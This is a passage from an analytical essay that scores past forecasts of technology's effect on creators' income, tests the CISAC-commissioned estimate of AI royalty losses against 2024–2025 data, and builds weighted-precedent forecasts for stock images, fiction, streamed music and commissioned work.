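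Forecasts of AI's use and its economic effects were closer. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd and most others also expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and he finds they were right.

Earlier forecasts underestimated what AI could do, but that doesn't show that forecasts of creators' income losses are too low by a similar amount. Income also depends on how quickly clients learn what the software can do, trust it and change how they buy, which needs a separate estimate. Forecasters still shouldn't assume that technical limits will last, since comic artists were once protected by the software's inability to keep characters consistent.

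### The scores

"None" means that the forecaster gave no figure, date or prediction on that point.

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sousa, 1906: amateurs and music teachers disappear | Partly right | Too large | None | Mostly wrong |
| Musicians' union, 1930–31: audiences will want live music back | Wrong | None | None | Right about musicians |
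| ASCAP, 1933: radio is ruining music and composers | Wrong | None | None | Right about theatre musicians, wrong about composers |
| IBM and Georgetown, 1954: useful machine translation in 3–5 years | Right | None | About 50 years too early | None |
| Anderson, 2004: demand moves from hits to niches | Depends on the measure | None | None | Right about listeners, doubtful for niche creators |
| Krugman, 2008: creators live from performances and extras | Partly right | Too large | None | Right about touring stars |
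| Official projection, 2012–22: 46% more translators' jobs | Right | Much too large | Too early | None |
| Johnson, 2015: musicians have not suffered greatly | Right about the average | Unclear | Looked back | Unproven |
| Grace and colleagues, surveyed in 2016: AI outperforms translators by 2024 | Right | None | About right for routine text | None |
| Goldman Sachs, 2017: $41 billion by 2030 | Right | On course | On course | Wrong about formats; none for musicians |
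| Goldman Sachs, 2024: recorded music grows 8.9% that year | Right | Nearly twice the actual growth | Too early | None |
| Goldman Sachs, June 2025: $31.4 billion that year | Right | 1% too low | Right | None |

Some of these scores are debatable. Someone who considers the decline in piano lessons a large loss would give Sousa a higher score, and a strict reader might say that machines still don't outperform the best translators.

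### Are totals easier to forecast than shares?

The forecasts of total revenue did better than the forecasts of who would gain or lose. This is to be expected, because errors in the parts of a total often cancel out. In 2023 Goldman raised its forecast of 2030 streaming subscribers by 15% for richer countries and cut it by 18% for emerging markets, but the total changed by only 5%.

If a total has four equal parts, and the forecast for each part has an independent error of about 20%, the error in the total is only about 10% because the errors partly cancel. A forecast of the income of session musicians or mid-list novelists covers only one part, so its error isn't reduced in this way.

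But the record is weaker support than it looks, because all three totals in the table come from one bank and cover a period when a new way of selling music was already growing. Anyone who in 1999 expected the market to keep growing would have missed its fall from $22 billion to $14 billion. We can't use Goldman's forecasts to judge how well people predict totals at the start of a disruption, which is the position AI forecasters are in.

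Forecasts of totals are also easier to check, because IFPI publishes recorded-music revenue every year but nobody publishes annual figures for the top 1% of musicians' share of income. Sousa's and Anderson's forecasts might look more accurate if someone had consistently measured amateur playing or niche musicians' incomes over the whole period.

Even an accurate forecast of total revenue would leave most of a creator's income unexplained. Goldman's June 2025 forecast was within 1% of the revenue that reached record companies, distributors and artists, but a studio guitarist could not have used it to predict whether she would earn more or less than the year before.

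### Are warnings right about people and wrong about art?

The forecasts by the musicians' union and ASCAP seem to fit this pattern, since theatre musicians lost their jobs and music carried on. Sousa's forecast fits it badly, because he named the wrong people as the main losers and his fears about composers concerned a law that later changed.

The two warnings that fit were also less impressive as forecasts than they seem, because both Weber and ASCAP were describing job losses that had mostly happened already. Their predictions about what would come next, such as whether audiences would demand live music again, did worse.

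Whether an art form survived depends partly on how broadly we define it. Music as a whole survived the arrival of sound films, but the skilled art of accompanying silent films live almost disappeared. Similarly, with AI, illustration could flourish while drawing for textbooks ceases to be a job, and people would disagree about whether an art form had died.

All three warnings came from people whose income was at stake, which gave them a reason to exaggerate but also good information. Weber's union, for example, had a good count of how many of its members were working. Trade bodies' reports of lost work therefore deserve more trust than their predictions about culture or audiences.

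### What a hand-picked list can support

These forecasts are on the list because people still remember them, and people remember forecasts that were famous, badly wrong or unusually prescient. They probably forget dull forecasts that turned out roughly right, as well as warnings about technologies that never displaced anyone. Forgetting those failed warnings would make warnings about displacement look more reliable than they are.

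The apparent accuracy of forecasts about AI itself depends heavily on which forecasts are selected. Todd's review finds that most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by August, one had come true and four were too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored their own unusually aggressive scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, later revised to 75%. These findings are compatible because surveys of cautious people and collections of bold public statements contain different forecasts.

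The list is also short. Suppose three of four forecasts of totals were right, but only one of four forecasts of shares. If chance alone decided which four of the eight were right, a gap at least that large in favour of totals would still occur about 24% of the time. The forecasts aren't independent either, since one bank made several of them and most concern music.

A fairer test would have people score every forecast from a fixed source, such as all the predictions in one trade magazine between 1995 and 2005, using rules written in advance. Researchers could then compare the accuracy of forecasts of totals and forecasts of shares without hand-picking examples, though they might struggle to find enough forecasts of shares. Nobody in the table predicted a top share or a median income as a number with a date, so there is almost no record to check for the forecasts that matter most to creators.

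## Current forecasts of creators' losses, and a forecast built from weighted precedents

PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024) contains a widely quoted forecast that by 2028 AI will put at risk 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of the revenue of people who write, direct and translate for film and television. The consultancy wrote the study for CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies for songwriters, screenwriters and other authors. Like Goldman Sachs's forecasts, this one gives amounts and a date, so people can check it, but it doesn't specify which musicians will lose income.

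### How the 24% was calculated

The consultants started with the €11.8 billion in music royalties that collecting societies took in during 2023. They projected each source of royalties to 2028 as if generative AI did not exist, then multiplied each projection by the fraction they expected AI-made music to replace.

| Source of royalties | 2028 without AI | Fraction replaced | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
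| Streaming, social media and other digital | €6.9 billion | 30% | €2.07 billion |
| Television and radio | €3.5 billion | 22% | €0.77 billion |
| Live and background music | €4.2 billion | 21% | €0.88 billion |
| CDs and video | €0.4 billion | 21% | €0.08 billion |
| Other | €0.7 billion | About 0 | About 0 |
| Total | €15.8 billion | 24% | €3.8 billion |

The 24% loss is relative to a 2028 without AI, so it doesn't mean that songwriters' royalties will fall by a quarter from today's level. Subtracting €3.8 billion from the €15.8 billion projected without AI leaves €12 billion, slightly more than societies collected in 2023. With inflation of 2% a year, collections would fall by about 8% in real terms over the five years.

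"Music creators' revenue" covers only royalties that pass through collecting societies, which mostly go to songwriters and their publishers. It leaves out concert fees and what record companies pay performers.

The film and television estimate rests on weaker data. It projects that creators will lose €4.5 billion, or 21% of about €21 billion in revenue. Collecting societies would handle only about €0.8 billion of that revenue. The rest is mostly upfront fees, which the consultants had to estimate from production budgets. They expected dubbing and subtitling translators to lose 56% of their revenue, and directors and screenwriters to lose 15–20%.

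In a separate calculation, PMP Strategy expected AI-made music to take about 20% of revenue on existing streaming services in 2028, or roughly €10 billion, and nearly 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which sell ready-made background music to film-makers and businesses. New services built around AI would add €1.4 billion. About 88% of the AI streaming revenue would therefore come at the expense of music made by people. That is twice the rate Reimers and Waldfogel assumed for books, but it is defensible for a pro-rata pool, where even AI plays that don't replace other listening take money from other tracks.

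The consultants used assumed rates rather than past cases, but those rates imply precedents. Their forecast for music libraries resembles what happened in stock photography, because buyers in both markets want something adequate and cheap. Their forecast for subtitlers resembles what happened with machine translation. In the identity, R grows and c falls. The calculation doesn't model changes in s, so it doesn't show whether a star and a beginner would each lose 24%.

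### Who chose the rates

The whole forecast depends on the fractions in the third column of the table. The consultants based these on workshops and about 50 interviews with people in the music, film and technology industries between July and September 2024, not on measurements. They then checked their assumptions with collecting societies and CISAC's own staff.

CISAC says it commissioned the study "to show the enormous value" that copyright works bring to AI companies. In the press release announcing the results, *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024), it called on policymakers to protect creators' rights. If AI companies had to pay licence fees, CISAC's members would collect them, so the people who helped set the rates had a reason to prefer high ones.

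The forecast could still be right, but its rates describe behaviour that had hardly begun, unlike the musicians' union's count of lost jobs in 1931. The consultants made some cautious choices, such as assuming that AI would not replace music at concerts.

Ancsy (2026), in *ProArt*, reports a similar forecast by a Hungarian alliance of rights organisations, which estimates that AI could cost the country's musicians and record companies 19% of their royalties in 2028. The analysts used market data and 16 interviews. This forecast supports CISAC's less than an independent estimate would, because the alliance has the same interest as CISAC and the analysts used much the same method, so the two forecasts could easily share an error.

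### The forecast against data for 2024 and 2025

Music royalties have so far kept pace with the consultants' forecast for a world without AI. They projected €12.4 billion for 2024, and collecting societies took in €12.59 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports*.

The 2025 total needs adjusting because it includes a new American member, the Mechanical Licensing Collective. Schlinger (2026), in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*, reports that collections for all kinds of creative work rose by 11.3% to €15.5 billion, and that the new member accounted for about 52% of the increase. Music collections were about €14 billion of the total, but would have been about €13.2 billion without the new member, which is what the consultants had projected for a scenario without AI.

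Digital royalties, where the largest losses were forecast, grew by 27.9%. Without the new member, whose money comes from streaming, they grew by roughly 12%, still more than the 9% a year in the no-AI projection. Television and radio royalties fell by about 3%, while the projection had them nearly flat. AI may have contributed to that fall, but so would viewers switching from broadcast television to streaming.

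These totals are a weak test of the forecast because most of the predicted loss falls in later years. The consultants' streaming figures imply a loss of only about €0.3 billion in 2025, or about 2% of all music collections. Their no-AI projection for 2024 was off by 1.5%, so a loss that small would be hard to detect.

AI's share of listening is a better test, and by that measure the forecast looks much too high. The consultants expected AI-made music to take about 5% of streaming revenue in 2025. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* reports that it had about 0.5% of plays on Deezer in November 2025, and that as many as 70% of those plays were fraudulent. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports that AI music's share on Apple Music was no higher in August 2026, but that the services think this may not last.

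To get from 0.5% in 2025 to 20% in 2028, AI's share would have to multiply by 3.4 every year. That rate is conceivable. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that AI music had reached 1–3% of plays on the platform by June 2026, at least double its share about seven months earlier. But if most of those plays are still fraudulent, AI's share of royalties has grown much less.

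The forecast for paying users of song generators also looks high. The consultants expected four mass-market services with six million subscribers each by 2028. Suno had just over two million in February 2026.

### Forecasts that use other methods

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public about the American economy. Each person gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy under each scenario.

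The economists gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet their overall forecasts stayed close to historical trends. If progress was rapid, experts expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attributed about half of the fall to AI. They disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

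The survey didn't cover creators, but its structure would suit forecasts of their income. Suppose two forecasters both give slow progress a 40% chance, moderate 35% and rapid 25%. Both expect illustrators' income to fall by 5% if progress is slow and by 15% if it is moderate. If progress is rapid, one expects a 50% fall because clients will stop hiring illustrators, and the other expects a 10% fall because clients will order more pictures. Their overall forecasts are falls of about 20% and 10%. Evidence about how clients behave might settle their disagreement, but better information about AI's abilities wouldn't. PMP Strategy forecasts a single path, so its forecast doesn't show disagreements of this kind.

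MIDiA Research expects many listeners to begin making music with AI, and forecasts that generative AI will take 38% of spending on music software, sounds and related services by 2033. That figure covers what people spend to make music, not what musicians earn. But the firm also expects music-making to compete with streaming services for people's time and money. If it does, AI would reduce R, which grows in the CISAC study's forecast.

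### Scoring the precedents on five features

None of these forecasts estimates how income will be divided among creators. The five precedents can help forecasters estimate this once they have decided how closely each one resembles the market in question. The table scores the features that affect income, first for the precedents and then for four markets that AI has entered.

| | Makes new works? | Cheap entry? | Buyers care who made it? | Commissioned? | Creators have a right to be paid? |
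|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sound | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Radio | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Napster and streaming | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stock photography | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Machine translation | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| **AI and stock images** | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| **AI and self-published fiction** | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| **AI and streamed music** | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
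| **AI and commissioned text or illustration** | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

Several of these scores are debatable:

- Recorded sound counts as commissioned because cinemas hired musicians for each performance, although the records themselves were catalogue work.
- Radio has a "yes" for the right to be paid because of songwriters. Performers on records would get a "no".
- Self-published fiction has a "no" because the Anthropic settlement covers only past books.
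- Commissioned work has a "no" for cheap entry because clients mostly do the work themselves, rather than hire from a crowd of new sellers.

The scores set each precedent's weight, which halves for every feature that differs from the case being forecast. A "partly" against a "yes" or "no" counts as half a difference. In a forecast for self-published fiction, stock photography differs by half a feature and keeps 71% of its weight, while recorded sound differs by three features and keeps 12.5%.

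### What each precedent predicts

The last column of the table below gives an illustrative change in real income for someone established before the technology arrived. The figures are rough judgements based on outcomes from earlier sections, and they combine changes in jobs, revenue and fees.

| Precedent | Who gains and who loses | Change in a typical established creator's income |
|---|---|---|
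| Recorded sound | Top share rises; many others lose the work altogether | −30% |
| Radio | Creators with an enforceable right collect fees; others get nothing | 0% |
| Napster and streaming | Revenue falls and partly recovers; most musicians earn little from recordings | −25% |
| Stock photography | Income per work falls; top share can move either way | −45% |
| Machine translation | Pay per job falls first, then the number of jobs; newcomers lose most | −30% |

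For example, the −45% figure for stock photography lies between Harmel's loss of about a quarter over five years and the two-thirds fall in Shutterstock's royalties per image. The −30% figure for recorded sound lies between the 13% fall in entertainers' employment that Koenig attributed to television and the loss of half the theatre musicians' jobs.

Weighting these outcomes gives a forecast for each market. The precedents took two to 26 years to unfold, so choosing a forecast date also takes judgement. The forecasts below are for 2032, ten years after ChatGPT's release, and cover people who don't sell AI-made work.

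| | Stock images | Self-published fiction | Streamed music | Commissioned text or illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sound | 6% | 10% | 8% | 21% |
| Radio | 4% | 7% | 11% | 4% |
| Napster and streaming | 8% | 14% | 23% | 2% |
| Stock photography | 66% | 56% | 46% | 15% |
| Machine translation | 16% | 14% | 11% | 59% |
| **Forecast change in income** | **−38%** | **−36%** | **−32%** | **−31%** |

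(The weights may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

The four forecasts are too close together for their differences to mean much. The weights are more useful for predicting how the loss would occur. A stock photographer should expect to earn less per picture, while a copywriter should expect lower fees and then fewer jobs.

All four figures are probably too pessimistic, because every precedent on the list is famous for disrupting somebody's income. A forecaster who allows a one-in-four chance that AI changes little in a given market would reduce each figure by a quarter, to −29%, −27%, −24% and −23%. The −24% for streamed music matches CISAC's headline figure only by coincidence, because it describes a typical musician, while CISAC's figure describes a total.

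### Updating the weights for self-published fiction

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that in most genres, revenue per title fell between 2023 and 2025 for self-published novels without AI text. Bayes' rule gives how far this finding should shift the weights on the precedents.

The calculation here gives each precedent a starting weight of 0.2. Basing the starting weights on the feature scores could count the sales data twice, because anyone who writes the scores today already knows roughly what those data show. Each likelihood is an illustrative guess at how probable the fall in revenue per title would be if AI affected novels as the corresponding precedent affected its own market.

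| Precedent | Starting weight | Likelihood | New weight | New weight if stock photography's likelihood is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sound | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Radio | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Napster and streaming | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Stock photography | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Machine translation | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

For stock photography, the starting weight times the likelihood is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The same products for all five precedents add up to 0.36, so stock photography's updated weight is 0.16 ÷ 0.36, or about 0.44.

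Stock photography gets the highest likelihood because an entry effect usually lowers income per work. Radio gets the lowest because licence fees have no obvious effect on what a new novel earns. Someone who thinks novel readers are loyal might lower stock photography's likelihood from 0.8 to 0.5, since loyal readers could keep buying from the same authors however many new books appeared. Stock photography's weight would then drop from 0.44 to 0.33 but remain the largest.

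That disagreement affects the weights more than the size of the forecast. Equal weights give a 26% fall in income, which the update raises to 34%, or to 32% with the lower likelihood. The starting weights matter more. With the feature-based weights from the previous table, stock photography would end up with 78% of the weight, and the forecast would be a 41% fall. If music and entertainment, photography and translation each got a third of the starting weight, stock photography would end up with 57%.

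A fall of 34% is far larger than the 3–9% that Reimers and Waldfogel's model implies for 2025. Under the model's central assumption about how readily readers switch between books, human-written novels would lose 34% of their sales only if AI books accounted for about 60% of reading in that market. AI books accounted for about 12% of reading among 2025 releases. If readers switched more readily (a σ of 0.75), the same loss would require an AI share of a little over 40%.

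The forecast from precedents therefore holds only if AI books become several times more popular than they are now. That may happen as the software improves and successful authors start using it, but a forecaster who doubts it should lean towards the measured figures. For a genre novelist who doesn't use AI, a 10–35% fall in income by 2032 seems a reasonable range. A 10% fall would require AI books to make up only about a fifth of reading.

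### Observations that would separate the precedents

The five measurements below would do more than reports of falling income to separate the precedents.

| Observation | What it would favour | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Top share | A rise, with top earners also making more money, favours recorded sound | No regular figures. On one stock-image platform, concentration to 2024 hardly changed overall but rose among sellers working without AI |
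| Income per work | A fall as works multiply favours stock photography | Lower for 2025 novels without AI text than for 2023 ones, in seven of eight genres |
| AI share of plays | A rise in genuine plays favours stock photography for streamed music | Under 0.5% on Apple Music in August 2026; 1–3% on Deezer in October, probably most of it fraudulent |
| Rates for commissions | Lower pay for a similar number of jobs favours machine translation | Freelance clients' budgets down an estimated 12% by September 2023, possibly by chance; European translators' prices fell in 2024 |
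| Licence money reaching creators | Regular payments that also cover new work favour radio | A one-off first instalment of about $2,200 per eligible book, due in late November 2026; sums from music licences are confidential |

The figures for top earners' share of income and for commission rates are the oldest and least complete, although they bear most directly on how income is divided. Collecting societies could supply some of the missing figures. They know what they pay each songwriter, so each year CISAC's members could publish the share that goes to the top 1% without naming anyone.

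A forecaster can decide in advance what AI share of plays would count against the CISAC forecast for streaming. The consultants expected AI tracks to take roughly 18% of streaming revenue from human-made music in 2028. If AI's share grew to that level from 5% in 2025 at a constant percentage rate, it would be about 12% in 2027. If AI-made tracks still have less than 2% of genuine plays on the large services at the end of 2027, the CISAC forecast will almost certainly fail, and forecasters should give stock photography less weight in forecasts for musicians.

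Supply figures can't serve the same purpose, even when they're large. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) reports that almost 40% of the music released worldwide in July 2026 used AI.

### When AI also chooses what people see and hear

AI could both supply creative works and choose among them, which none of the five precedents covers. In all five, people chose among the available works. Radio stations picked songs for their listeners, but a person had written every song they could pick, and ASCAP or BMI could charge for its use.

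A streaming service could generate its own background music and play it to people who ask for something calm. One technology executive told PMP Strategy that services could greatly increase their margins this way, because they would pay far less for copyright. If a $1 million royalty pool were divided by share of plays and the service's own tracks got 20% of them, the service would keep $200,000 that now goes to other people's music. It would then have a reason to recommend its own tracks even to listeners who slightly preferred other music.

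Listeners might not notice, since 97% of people in the blind test that Deezer commissioned in 2025 couldn't tell two AI-made songs from one made by people. In the 2026 survey, 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service recommended fully AI-made music, according to Wendel, but a service that owned the tracks would have little reason to tell them.

Deezer's low listening figures are a poor guide to what would happen on such a service, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations.

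The same could happen to commissioned work. A company might have an AI agent write an advertisement, make the picture, test a hundred versions online and keep the one that people click on most. No art director would compare an illustrator's portfolio with the machine's draft, or hire an illustrator to correct that draft at a lower rate. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the rapid scenario includes AI that can write a prize-worthy book and negotiate the contract for it.

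The feature scores don't work in such markets, because whether buyers care who made a work matters only if they, or someone acting for them, choose it. Creators' income would depend instead on who controls the recommendations and whether contracts or laws require that company to pay for human work. Record companies have some power because a service without famous singers would lose subscribers, but someone who makes anonymous piano music has none.

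The weighted average can't reach an outcome this far outside its cases, so the forecaster should give it a separate probability. With a 15% chance that AI controls the choice of background music, and a 90% fall in income if it does, a forecast of −32% becomes −41%. The forecaster should state that neither the 15% nor the 90% comes from a past case.
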